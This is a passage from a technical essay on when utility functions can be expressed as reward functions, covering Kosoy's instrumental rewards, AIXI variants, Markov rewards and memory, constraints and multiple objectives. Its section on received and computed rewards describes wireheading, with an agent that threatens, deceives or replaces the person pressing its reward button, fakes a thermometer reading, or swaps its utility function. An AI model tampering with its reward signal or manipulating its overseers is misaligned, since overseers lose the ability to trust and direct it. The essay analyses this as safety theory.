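This utility function doesn't asymptotically ignore the future. After a million $a$'s, the agent can still get 1 or 0 depending on what it does next. Armstrong's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. It guarantees that *every* reference policy works. For one particular reference policy to work with a bounded utility function, it is enough that its forecast converges to the utility along every infinite history. "Always $a$" meets this requirement, but "always $b$" fails it on the only history with nonzero utility.

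The drawback is that the penalty for a first $b$ grows without limit. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 194 at the fiftieth step and about 38,000 at the hundredth. No bounded reward function with a discount factor can rank policies as this utility function does. The utility function gives 0 to every policy that plays $a$ for $m$ steps and then plays $b$, whatever $m$ is, so a reward function with the same policy ordering must give all these policies the same return, say $c$. But if no reward exceeds $l$ in absolute value, the return of such a policy differs from that of "always $a$" by at most $2l\gamma^m/(1-\gamma)$, which tends to 0 as $m$ grows. The return of "always $a$" would then also have to be $c$, but the ordering requires it to be higher.

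As before, this does not rule out a bounded reward function with the right optimal policies. One such function gives 1 for each $a$ until the first $b$, and 0 from then on. "Always $a$" is optimal, and after a $b$ the agent's actions no longer matter, just as under the utility function. But the two functions rank gambles differently. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a coin flip between an endless run of $a$'s and an immediate $b$ has an expected return of 5, while a guaranteed run of a thousand $a$'s followed by a $b$ has a return of almost exactly 10. An agent with the bounded reward function therefore chooses the thousand $a$'s, which have a utility of 0, over the coin flip, which has an expected utility of ½.

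The discount factor causes this problem. If we drop it and let the agent simply add up its rewards, the first $b$ gives a reward of $-1$ whenever it comes, all rewards are bounded, and each infinite sum converges because it has at most one nonzero term. More generally, undiscounted differences between forecasts are never larger than the gap between the highest and lowest utility.

Some utility functions can't be written as a sum of rewards, even without a discount factor. Let the utility be 1 if the agent plays $b$ infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. No reward function, bounded or unbounded, discounted or not, has returns that converge to this utility on every history.

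Suppose there were one, and keep a running total of the (discounted) rewards as the agent acts. Let the agent play $b$ repeatedly. If it did so forever, its utility would be 1, so the running total must at some point exceed 0.9. At that point, switch the agent to playing $a$. If it played $a$ from then on, it would have played only finitely many $b$'s and its utility would be 0, so the running total must at some point fall below 0.1. Switch back to $b$ until the total exceeds 0.9 again, then to $a$, and keep alternating this way forever. The resulting history contains infinitely many $b$'s, so the total should converge to 1, but it can't converge because it keeps moving between values below 0.1 and values above 0.9.

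Changing the scale of the utility function doesn't help. A reward function that only ranked histories correctly would still give one return to all histories with infinitely many $b$'s and a lower return to all the others, so the same alternation between two numbers would rule it out. The choice of reference policy doesn't matter either, because the argument doesn't use one. No reward function works because the running total depends only on what has happened so far, and any finite sequence of actions can be followed by either infinitely many $b$'s or only finitely many.

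## When utility depends on things the agent cannot observe

People care about many things they never observe. Someone who posts a letter to a friend may care whether it arrives, even if the friend never replies. A utility function over worlds can express this directly, because a world includes what happened to the letter. This is harder to express with rewards, because someone has to work out each reward from the information available at that step.

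The standard repair replaces the utility of the world by its expected value, given everything the agent has seen and done:

$$\bar U(h) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid h)\,U(w).$$

This is a utility function over histories, and it gives every policy the same expected utility as the original:

$$\sum_w P(w\mid\pi)\,U(w) \;=\; \sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_w P(w\mid h)\,U(w) \;=\; \sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,\bar U(h).$$

Taking differences between forecasts then turns $\bar U$ into rewards, as in the previous section.

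The repair works because $P(w \mid h)$ is the same for every policy. All worlds with history $h$ contain the same actions, so the policy's probabilities for those actions multiply each world's probability by the same factor, which cancels when we condition on $h$. The cancellation can fail if something hidden in the world responds to the policy itself and not only to the agent's actions, such as a rival who has read the agent's source code. In that case, there may be no single function over histories that scores all policies correctly.

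### Beliefs inside the reward

Suppose Ann and Ben each want a letter to reach a friend, and neither will ever learn whether it did. Each can use airmail or sea mail. The world is either an "air world", where only airmail arrives, or a "sea world", where only sea mail does. Both senders have the same utility function, which is 1 if the letter arrives and 0 if it doesn't. Ann gives the air world a probability of 0.8, and Ben gives it 0.3.

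| Choice | Utility in the air world | Utility in the sea world | Ann's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airmail | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sea mail | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

No reward function over histories works for both Ann and Ben. Ann needs one that gives a higher reward for airmail, and Ben needs one that gives a higher reward for sea mail. If the letters came with a delivery receipt, this would be an ordinary disagreement about probabilities, because both senders could use the reward "1 for a receipt" and disagree only about how likely a receipt was. Without receipts, their reward functions have to differ to reflect their different beliefs about delivery.

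Evidence can bring the two reward functions closer together. Suppose Ann and Ben both hear a rumour, before posting anything, that is three times as likely in the air world as in the sea world. Ann's probability for the air world rises to 0.92 and Ben's to 0.56, so both reward functions now favour airmail. They still differ as long as the history leaves it uncertain which world is the real one.

Vanessa Kosoy points out in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) that the repair preserves expected utility but not *Bayesian regret*, the gap between what the agent can expect to achieve and what it could expect if it knew the true environment from the start. With the original utility function, a fully informed sender always picks the right service and gets 1, while Ann expects 0.8, so her regret is 0.2. With the repaired reward, airmail gives 0.8 in both worlds. Even a sender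 who knows which world is real can't get more than that, so Ann's regret is 0, although her letters go missing as often as before.

Regret measures how well an agent learns. If Ann posts a letter every day and never gets a reply, no learning method can reduce her true regret. Kosoy gives a similar abstract example, in which two hypotheses predict the same observations whatever the agent does but call for different actions. She adds that the repaired reward function may be much more complicated than the original, which would make a good policy harder to compute.

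### Rewards that an experiment could measure

Kosoy solves this by letting rewards depend only on differences that some experiment could detect. She defines an *instrumental state* by the probabilities of everything the agent would observe under each course of action it might take. Situations with the same probabilities are the same instrumental state, even if they differ in other ways. For Ann, "the letter arrived" and "the letter went missing" are the same state, so they must have the same reward. If she could phone her friend, they would be different states and could have different rewards, even if she never made the call.

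Under one of Kosoy's two definitions, an *instrumental reward function* is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state. Continuity means that two states get nearly the same reward if they predict nearly the same observations for long enough. Affine means that any mixture of states gets the corresponding average of their rewards. The affine requirement comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, since no experiment can distinguish a mixture of instrumental states from a lottery over them.

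A small case shows what this rules out. A box has two buttons, and the agent may press one of them, once. A light then turns green or red. The instrumental state is a pair $(p, q)$, where $p$ is the probability of green if the agent presses the left button and $q$ is the probability of green if it presses the right one. An equal mixture of $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ is $(½,½)$, and so is an equal mixture of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. An affine reward function must therefore satisfy

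$$R(1,1) + R(0,0) = R(1,0) + R(0,1).$$

The reward "1 if both buttons would give the same colour, otherwise 0" fails because the left side is 2 and the right side is 0. When both mixtures are possible and the agent has only one press, no experiment gives information about whether the colours match.

The other definition uses an experiment. The agent follows some policy that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, and a bounded function scores the resulting history. The reward of a state is the expected score if the experiment starts there. Kosoy proves that the two definitions pick out the same reward functions, so every continuous affine reward has an experiment whose score is correct on average.

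The agent can earn the reward without running the experiment, and running it may be a bad idea. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants paperclips to exist inside a box with a shutter. Opening the shutter lets the agent see inside but also makes the machinery thrash about and ruin the paperclips. The agent does best by opening the shutter occasionally to learn which levers work and otherwise keeping it closed.

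Kosoy's regret bound covers agents that can see which state they are in but don't know what it is worth. For example, a robot sorting gold and silver balls by weight can tell the metals apart by sight, but has to weigh some balls to find out which metal is heavier. The theorem assumes that the agent can't get permanently stuck in a bad situation and that the experiments have a bounded expected duration. It then guarantees policies whose Bayesian regret stays within a bound as the discount factor approaches 1. The bound depends on how long the experiments take, how much the agent's starting state matters in the long run, and how complex the set of possible reward functions is. Regret here is measured against an agent that also knows the true rewards. The complexity of the possible transition dynamics enters only through a lower-order term, though she warns that this term could be large in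 practice.

Restricting rewards in this way excludes some reasonable goals. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by stepping in front of a bullet. If a destroyed robot receives the same blank observation forever, everything after its destruction is a single instrumental state, so the reward from then on is the same whether the person lives or dies. General unobservable rewards handle this case easily, but without the guarantee of learning.

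### AIXI with a utility function

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, has a prior over every computable environment. It needs unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it, but it makes the options easy to compare. Take an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps. Every program $q$ that could be running the world gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so simpler worlds count for more. (Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a version with probabilistic environments, which weights each by the length of its shortest description.) The agent picks the policy with the highest weighted sum of scores, and there are at least three ways to score a program:

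- AIXI itself adds up the rewards that arrive with the observations, $r(o_1) + \dots + r(o_m)$.
- Anja Heinisch (2012), in *Universal agents and utility functions*, uses a utility function over the complete sequence of actions and observations, $U(a_1, o_1, \dots, a_m, o_m)$.
- Alex Mennen (2012), in *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, uses a utility function over the program and the actions, $U(q, a_1, \dots, a_m)$.

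Heinisch's version includes AIXI's as a special case, since the sum of the rewards is one function of the history. In Mennen's version, the program and the actions together determine everything that happens, so they amount to a world. He and Heinisch worked out in the comments under his post how to turn his utility function into one of hers:

$$\bar U(h) = \frac{\sum_{q\,\text{fits}\,h} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,U(q, a_1, \dots, a_m)}{\sum_{q\,\text{fits}\,h} 2^{-\ell(q)}}.$$

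This is the standard fix, with AIXI's prior as the prior. Heinisch's first attempt left out the weights, and Mennen pointed out that they belong inside the sum. The utility over histories therefore still depends on the prior. A program's length depends on the programming language, so two agents that use different languages can turn the same $U$ into different utilities over histories.

Both variants need conditions on $U$. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that, under some further assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined if the utility function is unbounded. Mennen therefore assumes that $U$ is bounded.

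Boundedness isn't enough for an agent that acts forever. In Mennen's example, the utility is $1 - 1/n$ if the agent first plays $b$ at step $n$, and 0 if it never does. Waiting one more step always looks better, so the agent waits forever and gets 0. He rules this out with a continuity condition, under which histories that agree for long enough have nearly equal utilities. (Without the condition, an agent can still choose a policy within some tiny $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value at the start, and stick to it.)

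*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines AIXI for any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal policy exists. If there are finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, a continuous utility function over infinite histories meets Armstrong's condition that the choice of policy eventually stops mattering. So the difference construction works for these agents with any reference policy, though the rewards may be unbounded.

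### Histories that stop

Some programs in AIXI's prior eventually stop producing observations, and no algorithm can remove all of them, so after some histories the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter discuss two ways to interpret the missing probability. It can be the chance that the agent dies, in which case the utility function must also score histories that end early. It can also be ignorance about what comes next, in which case the agent considers every way of spreading the missing probability over possible continuations. For this second interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic rule that uses whichever way gives the lowest expected utility.

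When the lowest possible reward is 0, the two interpretations give the same value to a discounted sum of rewards, because the worst continuation and a dead agent both earn 0 forever. The choice between them matters in an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call perilous. At each step the agent picks 1 or 2 and receives that number as its reward. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Picking 2 carries a 50% risk that everything stops before the reward arrives.

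Always picking 1 is worth $½ + ¼ + \dots = 1$. If stopping means death, always picking 2 is worth only 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 at every remaining step, because this environment has no lower reward. That adds another 2/3, so always picking 2 is worth 4/3 and becomes the better policy. (Wyeth and Hutter state only that the value rises. The figure follows from their formula.)

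Neither interpretation is clearly right. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they concede that treating it as ignorance doesn't justify pessimism. Under the death interpretation, the bodyguard robot at least has a reason to act. A history that ends with the robot in front of the bullet can have a high utility, because its utility is the expected utility of the world given that history.

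### Received and computed rewards

AIXI receives its reward from outside, as part of each observation. Heinisch describes an agent that earns a reward whenever a man named Bob presses a button. The agent may do what Bob wants, but it may also threaten him, deceive him, or replace him with someone more willing to press. All of these count as success because the agent's goal is to get the button pressed, not to achieve Bob's goals. Interfering with one's own reward signal in this way is called *wireheading*.

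Daniel Dewey, whom Heinisch cites, contrasted reward maximisers with utility maximisers in 2011. A reward maximiser tries to bring about futures in which it receives high rewards, so it has a motive to manipulate whoever or whatever provides them. A utility maximiser predicts what would happen under each plan and scores the prediction with the utility function it has now. Manipulating a signal helps it only if doing so leads to outcomes that this function scores highly.

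Suppose an agent has to keep a greenhouse warm. It can burn fuel or hold a match to the thermometer, and either way the thermometer reads 25 degrees. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for a reading of 25, both plans earn the same reward. A utility maximiser that assigns 1 to a warm greenhouse and 0 to a cold one instead estimates the probability that the greenhouse is warm, given everything it has done and seen. It might estimate 95% after burning fuel and 5% after holding the match to the thermometer, so the plans have expected utilities of 0.95 and 0.05.

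A commenter on Heinisch's post objected that this doesn't solve the problem, because the machine can only use its sensory data to tell real utility from apparent utility. The objection is partly right, since $\bar U(h)$ depends only on the agent's own actions and observations. But the history includes those actions, and the agent knows that it held up the match. More generally, an agent with coherent beliefs can't expect that following a plan will, on average, raise its estimate of utility above its present estimate for that plan. It can therefore predict that holding up the match will raise the temperature reading but leave the greenhouse cold.

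The objection still applies when the agent's model is wrong. If the model implies that a match warms the whole greenhouse, the utility maximiser will use the match. Mennen's utility function scores programs directly, and Heinisch made the related point that somebody must still specify which combinations of actions and environments involve deceiving the senses. Mennen replied that his agent already considers programs that produce the same observations while something different happens in the background. That is true, but the utility function must still identify a warm greenhouse inside an arbitrary program, and neither of them offered a way to write such a function. Even with a perfect model, a reward maximiser may fake its readings, whereas a utility maximiser with a good model and the right utility function has no reason to.

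A utility function stored in memory can also work like a received signal. Heinisch considers an agent that expects its utility function to change and judges its whole life by the function it will have at the end. Such an agent accepts any offer to replace its function with one that is always at its maximum. An agent that judges the offer by its present function accepts only if the consequences score well under that function. An agent with a utility function can therefore still wirehead, depending on which function it uses to compare its plans.

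A reader of Armstrong's post raised a different objection. Suppose world $w_2$ is better than world $w_1$, but moving from $w_1$ to $w_2$ is bad because it means killing everyone and replacing them with happier people. A reward function can penalise the move. The reader suggested that an agent with a utility function would move anyway and erase its memory of having done so.

The objection assumes that utility depends only on where things end up. But a world includes its past, so a utility function over worlds can also depend on the path. Suppose the utility is 5 for staying in $w_1$, 8 for being in $w_2$ from the start, and 0 for getting to $w_2$ by killing everyone in $w_1$. An agent that starts in $w_1$ then stays there. If its forecast assumes that it stays, moving earns a reward of 0 − 5 = −5, which is the penalty the reader wanted. Erasing its memory of the killings doesn't help the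 agent, because it is choosing between outcomes, and the killings would still have happened whatever it later believed.

### When someone else can see the outcome

So far the agent has had to estimate the hidden facts itself. In reinforcement learning, someone else often provides the reward and may see more than the agent does. Bowling and colleagues distinguish *subjective goals*, where the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, from *objective goals*, where the preferences belong to a designer with a separate stream of observations. That stream may include everything the agent sees and more.

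For objective goals, Bowling and colleagues define the preferences over the designer's histories and apply their theorem about step-by-step rewards to those histories. The designer also discounts the rewards before the agent receives them. If the designer's rewards are 4, 4 and 4 and the discount factor is ½, the agent receives 4, 2 and 1 and adds them up. The agent therefore doesn't need to know the discount factor or observe what the rewards depend on.

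This removes the difficulty with Ann and Ben if the friend who receives the letters hands out the rewards. She can give 1 for each letter that arrives, so the same reward function works for both senders. They can also learn from the rewards which service to use, which they couldn't do before. But the reward is again a signal from outside, so a sender who only wants high rewards might prefer to bribe the friend. And if the designer can't see the outcome either, they have to use an expected value too, so the reward depends on their prior.

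## Rewards that depend only on the latest step

The rewards in the previous two sections can depend on the whole history, whereas a Markov reward depends only on the latest step. In the two-step case, with "always $a$" as the reference policy, a second action of $b$ earned +1 after $a$ and −1 after $b$, so computing the reward requires remembering the first action.

Bowling and colleagues study Markov rewards in order to find out when Sutton's reward hypothesis holds. They assume that the agent has preferences over lotteries on histories of any finite length, so an unfinished history has a utility too, and no reference policy is needed. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the reward for a step $t$ after history $h$ can be the change in utility,

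$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h\cdot t$ is $h$ followed by $t$. These rewards telescope to the utility, so if rewards may depend on the whole history, the reward hypothesis holds for every agent that satisfies the axioms. But an agent or observer with limited memory can't compute such a reward in general. That leaves open which goals need no memory, and how much memory the others need.

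### An axiom about shared first steps

A step $t$ consists of one observation and the action that follows it. The history $t\cdot h$ starts with $t$ and continues with $h$, and the lottery $t\cdot A$ starts with $t$ and continues with a history drawn from the lottery $A$.

Lotteries let us compare the strength of two preferences without assigning utilities to the outcomes. Suppose an agent prefers $A$ to $B$ as strongly as it prefers $C$ to $D$. Then $u(A)-u(B)=u(C)-u(D)$, which rearranges to $u(A)+u(D)=u(B)+u(C)$. So the agent is indifferent between a fair coin flip between $A$ and $D$ and one between $B$ and $C$. If its preference for $A$ over $B$ is $\alpha$ times as strong as its preference for $C$ over $D$, it is indifferent between a lottery that gives $A$ with probability $1/(1+\alpha)$ and $D$ otherwise, and a lottery that gives $B$ with probability $1/(1+\alpha)$ and $C$ otherwise.

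The axiom that Bowling and colleagues add, *Temporal γ-Indifference*, uses this trick to say how a shared first step affects a preference. Putting the same step $t$ in front of two lotteries multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. The factor can depend on $t$ but not on the lotteries. In symbols, write $\sim$ for indifference and let $p=1/(1+\gamma(t))$. Every pair of lotteries $A$ and $B$ must then satisfy

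$$p\,(t\cdot A)+(1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t\cdot B)+(1-p)\,A.$$

If $\gamma(t)=1$, the axiom requires an agent facing a coin flip between two histories to be indifferent about which one starts with $t$, even if it likes one history much better than the other.

Their theorem states that preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and this new one if and only if there are a utility function $u$, which gives 0 to the empty history, and a Markov reward $r$ such that

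$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

To get the formula from the axiom, let $A$ be $h$ and let $B$ be the empty history. Taking utilities on both sides and multiplying by $1+\gamma(t)$ gives $u(t\cdot h)=u(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$, so $r(t)$ is simply $u(t)$. If we apply the formula repeatedly, a history of three steps has the utility

$$r(t_1)+\gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2)+\gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3).$$

This is a discounted return in which each step has its own discount factor, determined by the agent's preferences. If the factors are all 1, the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. If they all equal the same number below 1, it maximises an ordinary discounted return. A factor of 0 means that nothing after that step matters, as at the end of an episode.

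The reward function in the theorem is unique up to a positive factor, which rules out even potential shaping. Shaping shifts the long-run return of every policy by the same amount, but the preferences also rank unfinished histories, and shaping can change which of those has the higher total.

For an agent that never stops, Bowling and colleagues compare two policies by cutting both off after $n$ steps. One policy is at least as good as another if, for every $n$ from some point on, its lottery over histories is at least as good. This also covers agents that maximise their average reward per step, because a policy with a higher average eventually has a higher total. The method doesn't rank two policies if the better one keeps changing as $n$ grows.

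### Reading rewards and discounts off the utilities

An appendix to the paper gives an algorithm that turns preferences into rewards and discount factors. It lists the empty history, every single step, and every step taken twice in a row. It sorts this list by preference and searches for each item's break-even point between the best and worst items, up to a chosen tolerance. After shifting the resulting utilities so that the empty history gets 0, it sets

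$$r(t)=u(t), \qquad \gamma(t)=\frac{u(t\cdot t)}{u(t)}-1.$$

The formula for $\gamma(t)$ follows from $u(t\cdot t)=u(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(t)$. It is undefined when $u(t)=0$, but we can then replace the second $t$ with any history $h$ that has nonzero utility, which gives $\gamma(t)=(u(t\cdot h)-u(t))/u(h)$.

Suppose a holidaymaker assigns a utility of 4 to one beach day, 6 to two beach days, 10 to one museum day, and 19 to two museum days. A beach day has a reward of 4 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a museum day has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9. These four numbers determine the utility of every longer holiday. A beach day followed by a museum day is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, and the reverse order is worth 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.6.

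If a holidaymaker with these four utilities would rather end with the museum, their preferences violate the axiom. The algorithm wouldn't detect this, because it never compares holidays with two different kinds of day. It is meant for preferences already known to satisfy the axioms.

### Why the discount may have to vary

Most work in reinforcement learning uses one fixed discount factor. According to Bowling and colleagues, Pitis (2019) argued in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed factor can't capture every preference we might consider rational, and that the discount should be allowed to depend on the state and action. Even an ordinary episodic task uses two factors, one while the episode runs and 0 when it ends.

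Suppose there are two actions, $a$ and $b$, and we want a Markov reward that makes $ab$ the single best two-step history. With a fixed discount factor $\gamma$, $ab$ beats $aa$ only if $r(b)>r(a)$, but it beats $bb$ only if $r(a)>r(b)$, so no such reward exists. If the discount factor can depend on the action, we can set $r(a)=1$, $\gamma(a)=1$, $r(b)=2$ and $\gamma(b)=0$. Then $ab$ is worth 3, and the other three histories are worth 2. Action $b$ gives a higher reward than $a$ but reduces the value of all later rewards to zero, so it is best to take $b$ last.

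Pitis starts from preferences over pairs of a state and a policy, and adds two axioms and an assumption to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. (Bowling and colleagues count three axioms.) Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh get an equivalent result with a single extra axiom, which they call Memoryless:

$$A \succsim B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad t\cdot A \succsim t\cdot B,$$

where $\succsim$ means "at least as good as". In words, a shared first step never changes which of two continuations the agent prefers.

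According to a theorem by Bowling and colleagues, this axiom is equivalent to Temporal γ-Indifference without the upper limit of 1 on the factor. Their statement of the theorem allows a factor of 0, but the equivalence holds only if the factor is positive, as their proof assumes. If $\gamma(t)=0$, the agent is indifferent between all continuations after $t$. Temporal γ-Indifference allows this, but Memoryless forbids it unless the agent was already indifferent between them all. Unlike Temporal γ-Indifference, Memoryless also allows steps that make later differences matter more.

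Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also have an axiom called Additivity. If the outcomes of two gambles include $h\cdot A$ and $h\cdot B$ with the same probability, then replacing the opening $h$ in both with any other opening must not change the preference between the gambles. Together with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, Additivity is equivalent to Temporal γ-Indifference with every factor equal to 1, so the agent maximises an undiscounted sum of rewards.

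### The two-step case needs a memory

The utility function of the two-step case gives 1 to $ab$ and $ba$ and 0 to $aa$ and $bb$. It has no Markov reward, even with variable discount factors:

$$\begin{aligned}
u(ab)>u(aa) &\;\Rightarrow\; \gamma(a)\,\big(r(b)-r(a)\big)>0 \;\Rightarrow\; r(b)>r(a),\\
u(ba)>u(bb) &\;\Rightarrow\; \gamma(b)\,\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)>0 \;\Rightarrow\; r(a)>r(b),
\end{aligned}$$

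and these can't both be true. The first action changes which second action the agent prefers, which is exactly what Memoryless rules out. A clock wouldn't help. If the rewards could also depend on the number of the step, the same two lines would apply to the rewards at the second step. (One of the two-state counterexamples that David Abel and colleagues published in 2021 violates the axiom in the same way.)

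The repair is to include the previous action in the state. The reward can then depend on the previous action and the current one:

| Previous action | Reward for $a$ | Reward for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | 0 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0 |

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility on all four histories, and each depends only on the current state and action.

Both the agent and whoever calculates the reward need the memory. If the agent's policy can't depend on the previous action or the step number, it can only play $a$ with the same probability $p$ both times. Its actions then differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than ½.

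Temporal γ-Indifference now covers impossible sequences, such as the step "previous action $a$, play $b$" followed by a step whose previous action is $a$. Bowling and colleagues suggest a weaker version of the axiom that would apply only to sequences the memory can produce.

### How much an agent has to remember

The table above is a small *reward machine*, a finite-state machine that reads each step, updates its state, and outputs a reward. Adding the machine's state to the environment's state makes the reward Markov. Abel and Ho mention that researchers often use reward machines to represent goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "go to the bank, then to the post office, and never enter the park".

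A machine with finitely many states can follow patterns like this one but can't count without limit. If the utility is 1 when the history contains equally many $a$'s and $b$'s, the memory must store the difference between the two counts, which can grow with the length of the history. Some goals have no matching reward function even with unlimited memory, such as the earlier goal of getting infinitely many $b$'s. The proof for that goal already allowed rewards to depend on the whole history.

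To find the smallest memory that works, put two histories in the same class if the agent ranks all lotteries over continuations the same way after both. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the utilities of continuations after one history are then a positive affine transformation of those after the other. A single utility function $v_s$, with $v_s=0$ for the empty continuation, can therefore represent the agent's preferences after every history in class $s$. A step $t$ leads from class $s$ to some class $s'$, and for the same reason

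$$v_s(t\cdot h)=v_s(t)+\gamma(s,t)\,v_{s'}(h)$$

for some positive number $\gamma(s,t)$. So $v_s(t)$ works as a reward that depends only on the class and the latest step. The agent must remember which class its history is in, but nothing else. With positive discount factors, a smaller memory can't work, because two histories with the same memory state have the same rewards for every continuation and therefore the same ranking. Memoryless describes the case with only one class. In the two-step case there are two classes after the first action. (The factors $\gamma(s,t)$ can be greater than 1.)

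Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, merges histories for a much wider range of preferences over a fixed number of periods. The decision maker consumes something in each period, and past consumption can change their tastes and attitudes to risk, as when someone gets used to a high standard of living. A "risk aggregator" reduces the uncertain utilities of the next period to a single number, and a "time aggregator" combines this number with current consumption to give the value of a plan. Expected discounted reward is the special case in which the risk aggregator takes an average and the time aggregator discounts that average and adds the current reward.

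Haskell merges two histories into one state if they end in the same physical state, if every plan for the future is as good after one as after the other, and if they stay equivalent after any further shared step. Under a set of axioms and technical conditions, he proves that the decision maker can evaluate plans recursively from the merged state. He also proves that this state is minimal among those that are reachable by some history and support such a recursion.

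His criterion is stricter than the one above because it requires plans to be equally good, not just ranked the same. If an agent's utility counts past rewards, two histories with different totals so far remain separate, even when the agent should behave the same way from now on. In the two-step case, his rule keeps $a$ and $b$ separate after the first action but merges the four complete histories into two states, one for each utility.

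### Constraints

All of this assumes the agent has a utility function over histories. In a *constrained* Markov decision process, the agent maximises the expected total of a base reward, but only among policies for which the expected total of a second reward, the constraint reward, reaches a given level. Bowling and colleagues use an example with four histories to show that such an agent can violate independence and continuity. In their example, the agent chooses $L$ or $R$ twice, and the expected total of its constraint reward must not be negative.

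| History | Base reward | Constraint reward |
|---|---|---|
| $LL$ | 1 | −1 |
| $LR$ | 0 | −1 |
| $RL$ | 1 | −1 |
| $RR$ | 0 | 1 |

Let $A$ be a coin flip between $RL$ and $RR$, which has an expected base reward of ½ and an expected constraint reward of 0. The agent prefers $A$ to $LL$, because $LL$ breaks the constraint. An equal mixture of $A$ and $RR$ has a base reward of ¼ and a constraint reward of ½. An equal mixture of $LL$ and $RR$ has a base reward of ½ and a constraint reward of 0. Both mixtures meet the constraint, so the agent prefers the second, which has the higher base reward. Mixing both options with $RR$ reverses the preference, which violates independence.

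For continuity, let $B$ be a coin flip between $LR$ and $RR$, which just meets the constraint and has a base reward of 0. The agent prefers $A$ to $B$, and $B$ to $LR$ for certain. If continuity held, some gamble between $A$ and $LR$ would be exactly as good as $B$. But $A$ only just meets the constraint, so any chance of $LR$, however small, breaks it and makes the gamble worse than $B$. (Bowling and colleagues use $RR$ as the worst option here. That must be a slip, because $RR$ meets the constraint.)

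A weighted sum of the two rewards doesn't reproduce this objective. Within the constraint, the agent does best by ending up with $RR$ half the time and with $LL$ or $RL$ the other half. If we add $\lambda$ times the constraint reward to the base reward, $LL$ and $RL$ are worth $1-\lambda$ and $RR$ is worth $\lambda$. The agent never chooses $RR$ when $\lambda<½$ and always chooses it when $\lambda>½$. At $\lambda=½$ all three are equally good, so $LL$ is also optimal although it breaks the constraint. More memory can't help, because even a utility function over histories can't make an agent strictly prefer a coin flip to both of its outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery is an average over its outcomes, so it can't exceed the utility of the best one.

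Someone who cares about constraints may not be bothered by a violation of independence. Bowling and colleagues therefore point to a weaker requirement, *sequential consistency*, under which an agent's ranking of ways to continue a history shouldn't depend on what would have happened if things had gone differently. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent gets $RR$ or a choice between $LL$ and $A$. Before the flip, the agent plans to choose $LL$, because the chance of $RR$ makes up for $LL$ breaking the constraint. If the agent gets the choice instead, $LL$ breaks the constraint by itself, so an agent that applies its rule afresh switches to $A$, abandoning its plan although nothing unforeseen has happened.

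### Several objectives at once

Constraints are one way to combine several rewards. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that a single Markov reward with the same discount factor can reproduce the policy ordering of such a combination in a given environment only if some weighted sum of the rewards does. They require the whole ordering to match because a learner rarely finds an optimal policy in complex problems, so the reward must also rank suboptimal policies correctly.

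The theorem resembles John Harsanyi's 1955 result that a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions if the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. Except in special cases, the theorem rules out many natural objectives, such as maximising the lowest of several expected returns, giving one return strict priority over another, and reaching as many target levels as possible.

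Maximising the lowest return fails for the same reason as the constraint. If one policy earns returns of 1 and 0 on two rewards and another earns 0 and 1, each policy's lowest return is 0. Flipping a coin between them gives an expected return of ½ on each reward, so the agent strictly prefers the coin flip to either policy.

Even a sum of two objectives can fail to be Markov if they have different discount factors. Suppose a couple maximise the sum of their utilities, and one partner discounts by 0.5 per step and the other by 0.9. One outing gives the first partner 10, and another gives the second partner 9. For today, they choose the first outing. If delayed by one step, the outings are worth 5 and 8.1 today, so they plan the second one for tomorrow. The couple's preferences therefore violate Memoryless, even though each partner's satisfy it. They do satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms,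 and in this case memory helps, because a reward can represent their preferences if it also depends on how many steps have passed.

### Risk

A risk-averse agent may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists usually model this with a utility function that flattens out as the return grows. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least ½, and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable infinite trajectories the same way, then one return is a positive affine transformation of the other. A flattened version of a return ranks trajectories the same way but is not an affine transformation of it, so no other Markov reward with that discount factor can have it as its return.

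They leave open whether the theorem needs the condition on the discount factor, but the condition can't be dropped altogether. For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.1, and one reward function gives 0, 0.3 and 1 to three possible steps while another gives them 0, 0.6 and 1. The first step at which two trajectories differ then decides which has the higher return, because all later rewards together can't make up the difference. Both reward functions therefore rank all trajectories the same way, but neither return is an affine transformation of the other.

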